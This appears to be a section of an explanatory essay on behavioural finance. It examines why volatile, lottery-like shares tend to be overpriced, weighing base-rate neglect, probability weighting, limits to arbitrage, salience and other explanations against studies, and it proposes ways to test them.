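Base-rate neglect should also make very safe shares too cheap. If the chance of success were 95%, the same buyer would judge it to be 85% and pay 85 for a share worth 95, for an average gain of 12%. This matches the direction of the market data, in which the calmest fifth of shares did better than theory predicts. But a share with an even chance of paying 100 or nothing would sell for the correct price of 50, even though its owner would either double the money or lose all of it. The error distorts the price of shares whose success is rare, while Baker and colleagues sorted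 shares by volatility, which often but not always accompanies rare success.

The best evidence that people overestimate rare successes in the stock market comes from *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019), which used professional analysts' forecasts of companies' earnings growth over the next three to five years. For each December from 1981 to 2015, it compared the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts, averaging 38% a year, and the tenth with the lowest, averaging 4%. Over the following year, the shares with the highest forecasts returned 3% and those with the lowest returned 15%.

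The favoured companies had been growing quickly, and a few became exceptionally successful. The analysts were right to think that the next Google was more likely to be in this group, but they greatly overestimated how many Googles it contained. They lowered their forecasts in later years as growth slowed. The lower forecasts also explain why the shares did badly, since buyers of an overpriced share lose from the overpricing only when the price falls back towards its true value. A share that stayed overpriced by the same proportion would rise as fast as any other.

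These results support the claim that exaggerated hopes raise prices, with two reservations. First, the researchers sorted shares by growth forecasts, though the favoured shares also had higher betas and the pattern overlaps statistically with the low-beta pattern. Second, they estimated that forecasters react to news about twice as strongly as they should, which corresponds to a weight of about 2 on the case evidence (c) in Grether's formula. A person can make that mistake while giving the base rate its full weight.

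### Why informed investors leave the price alone

An investor who knows that the invented share is worth 5 would like to profit from the buyer who pays 15. If enough informed investors did so, the price would fall to 5 despite the buyer's mistake. Limits to arbitrage are the costs and rules that prevent this.

Investors usually bet against a share by selling it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later to return to the lender. Someone who shorts the invented share at 15 makes a profit of 10 on average. But one time in twenty the company succeeds, and the short seller has to pay 100 to buy back a share sold for 15. The lender also charges a fee until the share is returned. Baker and colleagues point out that the most volatile fifth consists mainly of small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade in quantity and hard to borrow.

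Other researchers have better evidence that these obstacles matter. *Anomalies and Their Short-Sale Costs* (Muravyev, Pearson and Pollet, 2025) examined 162 anomalies, which are patterns that seem to let investors profit by buying one group of shares and shorting another. The average profit was 0.14% a month before borrowing fees and −0.01% after. *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma, 2020) studied a trial in which US regulators relaxed the rules on short selling for a nearly random set of shares. Eleven well-known anomalies became weaker among those shares, as one would expect if the rules had been keeping them mispriced.

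Buying more of the calm shares requires no short selling, so something else must hold investors back there. Baker and colleagues blame the way institutions judge their fund managers. A typical manager has to beat a benchmark, such as an index of 500 large US companies, without borrowing money and without straying far from it. For this manager a calm share is a problem even when it is cheap, because theory expects it to earn less than the market:

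undervaluation needed = (1 − beta) × (market return − safe rate)

In the 2009 example, the share has a beta of 0.8 and the market is expected to earn 5 points more than the safe rate. At a fair price the share would earn only 4 points more, so each dollar the manager moves from the market into the share is expected to earn 1 point less. The manager gains only if the share is undervalued by more than 1 point a year. The 2009 paper mistakenly gives this threshold as 2.5 points, which is correct for the 2011 version, where the beta is 0.75 and the market premium is 10 points. In the 2011 example, a manager who finds a calm share undervalued by 2 points a year does better to sell it, which lowers its price further.

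Managers also answer for how far their results stray from the benchmark. Institutions often account for this with the information ratio, which is the average return in excess of the benchmark divided by the volatility of that excess. Among the 1,000 largest companies, the least volatile fifth had an information ratio of 0.08. Over the same years, a simple strategy of buying shares that looked cheap relative to the company's accounts had a ratio of 0.51. A manager who can stray only so far from the benchmark would be sensible to do so with a strategy like that rather than with low-volatility shares.

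A manager could solve this problem by borrowing a third of the fund's value and investing it, along with the fund's own money, in calm shares with a beta of 0.75. The fund would then move with the market and keep the extra return. But few mutual funds borrow, and the five largest that actively picked US shares had no borrowing when Baker and colleagues checked in July 2010.

The benchmark better explains why managers fail to buy underpriced calm shares than why anyone holds the most volatile ones. The most volatile shares lagged the market by almost 6 points a year, more than enough for a benchmarked manager to want fewer of them. But a manager who owns none can push the price down further only by selling short. The overpricing of these shares therefore depends mainly on the obstacles to short selling.

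Baker and colleagues accept that their explanation is difficult to test directly. The anomaly grew somewhat after 1983, while institutions' share of the market was rising towards 60%, but much else changed in those years. In *Investors Love Lottery Stocks*, Swedroe describes research that is harder to reconcile with their explanation. It found that the beta anomaly was strong among shares that institutions seldom own and absent among those they own heavily, whereas one would expect the reverse if benchmarks were the main cause.

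In their model, if benchmarked managers control enough money, high-beta shares will earn less than theory predicts even when everyone judges every company's chances correctly. Baker and colleagues doubt that this alone could make risky shares earn less than safe ones, so their explanation still relies on investors' mistakes in judgement.

One of their results shows that the psychology is most useful for explaining the prices of small companies. They separated the effects of beta and volatility, which usually go together. Among large companies, shares with a high beta relative to their volatility earned the least, while shares with a high volatility relative to their beta earned more than others. Someone looking for the next Microsoft cares about the company's own prospects and has no reason to prefer a share because it moves with the market. If such buyers had set the prices of large companies,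 high volatility should have lowered returns there, but it did so only among small companies.

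## Other explanations for overpriced speculative shares, and how to test them

Low returns can show that buyers paid too much for a share, but not why. Suppose Ann and Ben each pay 15 for the invented share with a 5% chance of paying 100. Ann thinks the chance is 15%. Ben knows it is 5%, but he enjoys owning something that might pay 100. Both lose two-thirds of their money on average, and the price record would be the same for either of them.

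Economists describe people like Ben with probability weighting, which means acting as if a small chance were larger while knowing its true size. A common formula comes from Tversky and Kahneman's work of 1992:

w = qᵟ ÷ (qᵟ + (1 − q)ᵟ)^(1/δ)

Here q is the true chance, w is the weight a person gives it when choosing, and δ measures the distortion. If δ is 1, w equals q. If Ben's δ is 0.53, he treats a 5% chance as 15%. Ann would reach 15% if d, the weight she puts on the base rate, were 0.59.

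| True chance | What Ann believes (d = 0.59) | How Ben acts (δ = 0.53) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 37% |
| 95% | 85% | 71% |

A share with an even chance of success is little help in practice for telling Ann and Ben apart. Ann would pay 50 for it and Ben only 37, but anyone who dislikes risk would also pay less than 50.

### A taste for long odds

Baker and colleagues illustrate the taste for lotteries with a choice between a guaranteed $5 and a 0.1% chance of $5,000. Most people take the gamble, although both options are worth $5 on average. A cheap, volatile share is a similar gamble because its owner can lose only the purchase price but might gain many times that amount.

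Real volatile shares differ from steady ones in many ways besides their odds. Corgnet, Kpegli and Magnani (2025), in *Stocks as Lotteries?*, avoided this problem by creating a market in a laboratory in Lyon. In each of 13 sessions, ten people traded two risky assets and a safe one, all of whom knew the odds. The first risky asset paid 156 or 84 with equal probability. The second had the same payoffs in some rounds, but in others it had a 5% chance of paying 277 and otherwise paid 112. Both versions of the second asset were worth about 120 on average and had the same standard deviation. The experimenters also varied the supply, from 55 units of each risky asset to 100 of the first and 10 of the second. The table shows the average return a buyer could expect at the market price.

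| Payoffs of the asset | Large supply | Small supply |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 156 or 84 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% chance of 277, otherwise 112 | 8% | −5% |

When the lottery-like asset was scarce, traders paid about 126 for it, though its expected value was 120. Since it always paid at least 112, they were spending about 14 on a 5% chance of another 165, a price that would be fair if the chance were nearly 9%. They had read the true odds, so people can overpay without being wrong about them.

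In the standard theory of risk, an asset that earns a positive return when plentiful should not earn a negative one when scarce, because as a holding gets smaller, the appeal of its possible large gain fades faster than the dislike of its risk. Corgnet and colleagues therefore favour probability weighting as the explanation. They estimated each trader's δ from choices among 12 lotteries and found that the scarce lottery-like asset earned less in sessions where the typical trader had a lower δ. But with only 13 sessions this link is uncertain, and it was not significantly stronger than the link for the scarce asset with even payoffs.

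*Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2019) used lotteries with real prizes to measure probability weighting in a representative survey of households. People who gave more weight to small chances tended to own lottery-like shares and to spread their money across too few investments. They were also more likely to own no shares at all, perhaps because they overweighted the small chance of a crash. In a 2018 survey of more than 10,000 investors on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, answers about gambling helped predict who bought lottery-like shares.

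Researchers often identify lottery-like shares by their largest recent daily gains. A study by Hsu and Chen, described by the investment site Alpha Architect, averaged the returns on each US share's five best days in a month, using data from 1965 to 2015. Shares with high averages tended to be cheap, volatile and hard to trade. After adjustment for several known patterns, the gap in returns between the highest and lowest groups was about 1.9 percentage points a month at first but later shrank to an insignificant 0.4.

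Hsu and Chen treated these gains as a measure of investors' attention. They also suggested that people who like lotteries may believe a share that has just jumped will jump again. Their results therefore can't distinguish between attention, a taste for gambling and a mistaken belief.

Other evidence counts against the idea that buyers simply like long odds. In an experiment reported in Neuroscience News' *Psychology of Stock Choices*, people preferred shares that did well often to shares with occasional large gains. They changed their preference when they saw altered data in which the risky shares often did better. This resembles Hertwig's finding that people who had sampled gambles avoided those with a rare prize. Some people may therefore buy newly floated shares because they mistakenly believe that such shares usually do well, not because they like long odds.

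### When optimists set the price

A share can be overpriced even when investors are right on average. Suppose their estimates of the invented share's chance of success are spread evenly between 1% and 9%, averaging 5%. Nobody can sell short, each investor can buy one share, and there are enough shares for only a quarter of the investors. The most optimistic quarter will buy them all at a price of about 7, because the least optimistic of these buyers puts the chance at 7%. If the company were easier to judge and estimates ranged only from 4% to 6%, the price would be 5.5.

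Overconfident optimists trust their own estimates too much to wonder, as a sensible optimist might, why most other investors think the share is worth less. Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which people give a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the population of Massachusetts. The ranges are usually far too narrow, and people do even worse with less familiar places, such as Bhutan.

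Hirshleifer (2015), in his review *Behavioral Finance*, also reports that overconfidence is greater when a judgement is hard to make. If so, it should affect the prices of volatile companies most, since their futures are hard to predict. He cites supporting evidence that shares priced low relative to a company's accounts tend to outperform expensive ones, and by a larger margin among companies that spend heavily on research. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from returns and not from measurements of confidence.

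Disagreement among investors can add to the overpricing that base-rate neglect causes. If investors' estimates averaged 15% instead of 5%, the most optimistic quarter would pay more than 15. To tell how much each contributes, researchers would have to collect estimates from people who don't own the share as well as those who do. If disagreement were the only cause, the average estimate across both groups should be about right, and only the owners' average should be too high.

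### Attention and salience

People can't buy a share they have never thought about. Hirshleifer describes how EntreMed's share price jumped about 600% over a weekend when news about a cancer drug appeared again, five months after it first became public. The second report contained nothing new about the company's chances, but it evidently made more investors notice the company.

Individual investors can buy any of thousands of shares, but they usually sell only shares they already own. A company in the news can therefore attract more buyers than sellers, even if the news is bad. Volatile shares are more likely to be in the news, so attention could make them overpriced without anyone comparing them to Microsoft.

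Salience theory offers a different explanation, in which investors give too much weight to whatever stands out. Cosemans and Frehen (2017), in *Salience Theory and Stock Prices*, tested it by comparing each share's daily return, r, with the market's return on the same day, m:

salience = |r − m| ÷ (|r| + |m| + θ)

The vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored, and θ is a small positive constant. If θ is 0.1, a share that rises 5% on a day when the market is flat has a salience of 0.33. If the market also rises 5% that day, the share's salience is zero.

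In Cosemans and Frehen's model, investors predict a share's return from its daily returns over the past month, giving extra weight to the salient days. Their forecast is too high when the share's best days were salient and too low when its worst days were. The researchers ranked US shares by this error. The tenth of shares with the most inflated forecasts then earned 1.91 percentage points a month less than the tenth with the most depressed forecasts. The gap was 0.80 points when companies were weighted by size.

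The gap remained when Cosemans and Frehen controlled for skewness and each share's largest daily gain, so a preference for lottery-like shares does not fully explain it. It was wider among shares with more individual owners. The gap disappeared when they used returns calculated from one day's opening price to the next, which individual investors seldom see.

The attention explanation predicts that shares whose worst days stood out should be overpriced, because bad days put a company in the news and attract buyers. Salience theory predicts that they should be underpriced, because investors dwell on the bad days themselves. These shares earned high returns afterwards, which fits salience theory.

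Salience is similar to base-rate neglect in that something striking gets too much weight. But Cosemans and Frehen's investors are misled by a share's own returns over the past month. They could make this mistake even if they knew the exact failure rate for companies and gave it full weight.

### Investors who can't borrow

Investors may also pay a lot for risky shares because they can't or won't borrow. Suppose the market is expected to earn 5 percentage points a year more than the safe rate, and an investor wants 7.5. She could borrow half as much as she has and put everything in the market. If she can't borrow, she might buy shares with a beta of 1.5, which should also earn 7.5 points more than the safe rate. If many investors do this, they raise the prices of high-beta shares and lower those shares' later returns. Alpha Architect mentions a related explanation, that fund managers' bonuses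 work like options. A manager who receives a bonus after a good year but doesn't pay one back after a bad year gains from volatility.

Limits on borrowing can explain why risky shares earn only a little more than steady ones, but not why the most volatile fifth of shares in Baker and colleagues' data earned less than the safe rate. An investor seeking higher returns would choose government debt over those shares unless they misjudged the shares' prospects.

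The theory also applies only to beta. Volatility that comes from one company's own fortunes doesn't raise its expected return, so it shouldn't attract investors who can't borrow. The theory therefore fits Baker and colleagues' results for large companies but not for small ones, where volatility itself went with low returns. Something else must explain those low returns, such as a taste for lotteries or exaggerated hopes.

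### Unprofitable companies

Some researchers doubt that volatility itself has much to do with the low returns on volatile shares. Alpha Architect reports that the returns on low-volatility strategies are well explained by a model with five factors (beta, company size, share price relative to book value, profitability and how fast a company invests) plus a sixth for the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. On this view, volatile shares have done badly largely because they are often issued by unprofitable companies that are expanding quickly, and the shares of such companies tend to do badly whether or not they are volatile.

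This is only a partial answer, because it doesn't explain why investors pay too much for unprofitable companies that are expanding quickly. It also makes the psychological explanation harder to test. In Bordalo and colleagues' study of analysts' forecasts, 31% of the companies with the highest growth forecasts were losing money. These companies had been on the stock market for about 7 years on average, compared with 27 for those with the lowest forecasts. The gap in returns between the two groups was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for profitability, or for the tendency of low-beta shares to do well.

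Many people expect the next great success to look like a young, unprofitable, fast-growing company. If investors overpay for companies because of these traits, statistically controlling for the traits will also remove the effect of that mistake. The five-factor results are therefore evidence against volatility as the cause, but not against exaggerated hopes.

### The record since 2010

Baker and colleagues' return figures end in 2008. The financial crisis and published research on the anomaly then led many people to buy low-volatility funds. By October 2017 the three largest held almost $30 billion, according to Alpha Architect, and this demand had made low-volatility shares more expensive. These shares had usually been cheap relative to the companies' accounts, and at such times they beat the market by an average of 2.0%. When they were expensive, as they were in 2017, they lagged it by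 1.4%.

Volatile shares may still be poor investments even when calm shares are expensive. Alpha Architect argues that the anomaly comes mostly from the very poor returns of volatile shares, and that investors can benefit just by avoiding them. Hsu and Chen combine the years up to 2015 with the previous 45, so their results don't show whether volatile shares have been as overpriced since 2010 as they were before.

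### What analysts expected

To separate mistaken beliefs from tastes, researchers need to know what people believed. In Bordalo and colleagues' study, analysts expected the earnings of their favourite tenth of companies to grow by 39% a year on average. Over the next five years, the earnings of those companies grew by an average of 11% a year, compared with 8% for other companies, counting only companies that were profitable at both the start and the end of the period.

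The evidence that analysts expected too many future Googles is indirect, because analysts give one growth figure for each company and don't state the chance that it will become a star. If one company in ten will become a star and nobody can tell which, a good analyst should give all ten the same moderate forecast, so extreme forecasts should be rarer than extreme results. Among the favoured companies, extreme forecasts were much more common than extreme results, which suggests that analysts exaggerated the number of future stars.

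Bordalo and colleagues also checked whether errors in beliefs were large enough to explain the low returns. They fitted a model to companies' earnings and analysts' forecasts, then used it to predict the difference in returns between favoured and unfavoured shares, which they had not used to fit the model.

| | Lowest growth forecasts | Highest growth forecasts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return predicted by the model | 14.0% | 5.4% | 8.6 points |
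| Actual return | 15% | 3% | 12 points |

Mistaken forecasts alone could account for about 70% of the gap. This is stronger evidence of mistaken beliefs than low returns by themselves, since people with accurate beliefs and a taste for lotteries would have no reason to forecast poorly.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the analysts' errors. Over the following year, they lowered their growth forecasts for the favoured companies by an average of 2.6 points, and they lowered them even for companies whose earnings had beaten expectations. The gap in returns was also wider in industries with volatile earnings (16.6 points) than in steadier ones (9.8 points). *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, a later study of S&P 500 companies by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, found that high growth forecasts predicted both disappointing earnings and low returns, for individual companies and for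 the whole market.

However, the investors who buy the shares may not share the analysts' hopes. Analysts are also too optimistic about companies in general. Even if investors do believe the analysts, the evidence doesn't show which mental process is responsible. Kahana and colleagues call Bordalo's model ad hoc and argue that their own theory of memory can explain similar patterns in share prices.

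### The next Google

Shares in companies whose assets have grown quickly have done badly on average. *Can the Representativeness Heuristic Explain the Asset Growth Anomaly?* (He, Kapadia and Tice, 2021) suggests that investors think of fast growth as typical of "the next Google" and so overestimate how many fast-growing companies will become one.

If this is right, the mistake should be worse when many fast-growing companies have recently had high returns, because success then seems more typical of fast growth. According to a summary of the results on the financial website Advisor Perspectives, after such periods shares in slow-growing companies outperformed those in fast-growing ones by 18% over three years, compared with 5% at other times. The chance of a crash in the shares of fast-growing companies was 15.6% after such periods and 4.4% at other times.

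These results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. When fast-growing companies have had high returns, their shares have also become more expensive, and investors in general tend to be optimistic. The researchers found that their measure predicted returns better than a standard measure of investors' mood did, but both measures show what investors think only indirectly.

Their comparison of companies with different risks of default is more useful here. A fast-growing company that might go bankrupt looks like a promising venture, and investors impressed by its growth might overlook the risk. The table shows how returns differed after adjusting for four common factors.

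| Comparison | Difference in monthly return |
|---|---|
| Fast growth minus slow growth, low default risk | +0.10% |
| Fast growth minus slow growth, high default risk | −0.64% |
| High default risk minus low, slow growth | −0.18% |
| High default risk minus low, fast growth | −0.92% |

Fast growth went with low returns only among companies at high risk of default, and high default risk went with much lower returns among fast-growing companies than among slow-growing ones. A simple taste for long odds would not by itself explain this difference, because it would lead people to overpay for any company that will probably fail but might recover, including those that are barely growing.

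He and colleagues also found that analysts' earnings forecasts were especially over-optimistic for fast-growing companies with a high risk of default. Their shares tended to fall when the companies announced earnings, which suggests that investors had been too optimistic as well. The shares did particularly badly in recessions, so safety in bad times can't explain why investors accepted such low returns.

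The comparison is still not a clean test of resemblance. Two companies with the same risk of default may have very different chances of a large gain. The fast-growing one may have the better chance, so investors who knew the odds exactly might prefer it, as they would a lottery ticket with a better chance of a big prize. Fast asset growth is also a rough measure of promise, since a company can double its assets by buying an unpromising competitor.

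### What investors say

Researchers can also ask investors why they bought a share. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (NTU, 2025) describes a survey of people who owned the kind of shares that research had identified as overpriced. 64% of professional investors and 81% of individual investors gave "upside potential" as their main reason for buying. Many called their shares lottery-like opportunities.

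The answers suggest that both groups were attracted by possible large gains, but Ann and Ben could both truthfully have given upside potential as their reason. To tell the two cases apart, the survey would have had to ask how likely respondents thought a large gain was.

A Dutch experiment in 2013 did ask people about probabilities. Participants imagined investing €100 each in the electronics company Philips and a fund that followed the Amsterdam stock index. For each investment, they divided 100 balls among eight ranges of value to show how likely they thought it was to end up in each range after a year. They then divided a real €100 among the two investments and a savings account, knowing that one participant in ten would receive the proceeds.

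Participants expected more positive skewness than either investment had shown in the past, although they expected lower average returns, which suggests an exaggerated belief about large gains. But among participants who expected the same average return and volatility, those who expected more skewness tended to invest more, which suggests a taste for long odds. The same people may have had both the exaggerated belief and the taste.

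However, the highest range was "more than €115". Someone who put ten balls there might have been thinking of a 20% gain or a tenfold one. To find out whether investors overestimate the chance of another Microsoft, a survey would need much higher ranges and questions about companies much smaller than Philips.

### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose 5% of a certain kind of company succeed, and a success pays 100. One of them resembles a famous winner, and the resemblance is twice as common among successes as among failures. Its true chance of success is then about 10%. The table shows what four buyers would say and pay, assuming none of them dislikes risk.

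| Buyer | Chance the buyer states | Price the buyer pays | Price after learning that 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistake | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Thinks 15% of such companies succeed (selection neglect) | 26% | 26 | 10 |
| Knows the 5% rate but underweights it (d = 0.6) | 25% | 25 | 25 |
| Judges correctly but likes long odds (δ = 0.53) | 10% | 19 | 19 |

If publishing the failure rate didn't lower the price, the cause could be either base-rate neglect or a taste for long odds. To tell which, researchers would need to ask buyers how likely they thought the venture was to succeed. If the price did fall, some buyers might already have known the rate but not thought about it until they saw it. Researchers should therefore ask buyers for the failure rate before showing it to them.

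A better test of base-rate neglect would copy the engineer-lawyer experiment. Everyone would read the same description of a company, but one group would be told that 5% of such companies had succeeded and the other that 20% had. By Bayes' rule, the 20% group's stated odds of success should be 4.75 times the other group's, however promising people found the description. With a d of 0.6, they would be only about 2.5 times as high. People who have accurate beliefs but like long shots would show the full 4.75-fold difference in their stated odds, though not in what they were willing to pay.

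Market prices could provide another test. Consider a promising young software company and a failing chain of shops that might still recover, with equally volatile shares and the same small chance of a large gain. The explanations imply different answers about which share should be more overpriced:

| Explanation | More overpriced share |
|---|---|
| Resemblance to famous winners | The software company |
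| Taste for long odds | Neither |
| Disagreement and costly short selling | Whichever investors disagree about more |
| Attention | Whichever has been in the news more |
| Salience | Whichever has had more striking good days recently |
| Limits on borrowing | Whichever has the higher beta |

These predictions are inferences from the theories. The closest evidence for the prediction about resemblance is He and colleagues' comparison of fast-growing and slow-growing companies. A full test would have to match companies on all the other traits in the table, which would be difficult because promising companies also tend to be in the news and to divide opinion.

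A randomised trial would avoid the need for matching. In *Higher-Order Beliefs and Risky Asset Holdings*, Gorodnichenko and Yin (2024) report one on beliefs about the whole stock market. They gave randomly chosen American investors information that changed those investors' expected returns. People who came to expect higher returns chose to put more of their money in shares.

In a similar trial, researchers could tell some investors the failure rate for small, unprofitable companies and tell others an unrelated fact. Before and after, each investor would estimate one such company's chance of success and say how much they would pay for its shares. If people lowered both their estimates and their bids, they had been overpaying at least partly because of mistaken beliefs. If they lowered their estimates to the correct level but bid the same amount, they would be behaving like Ben.
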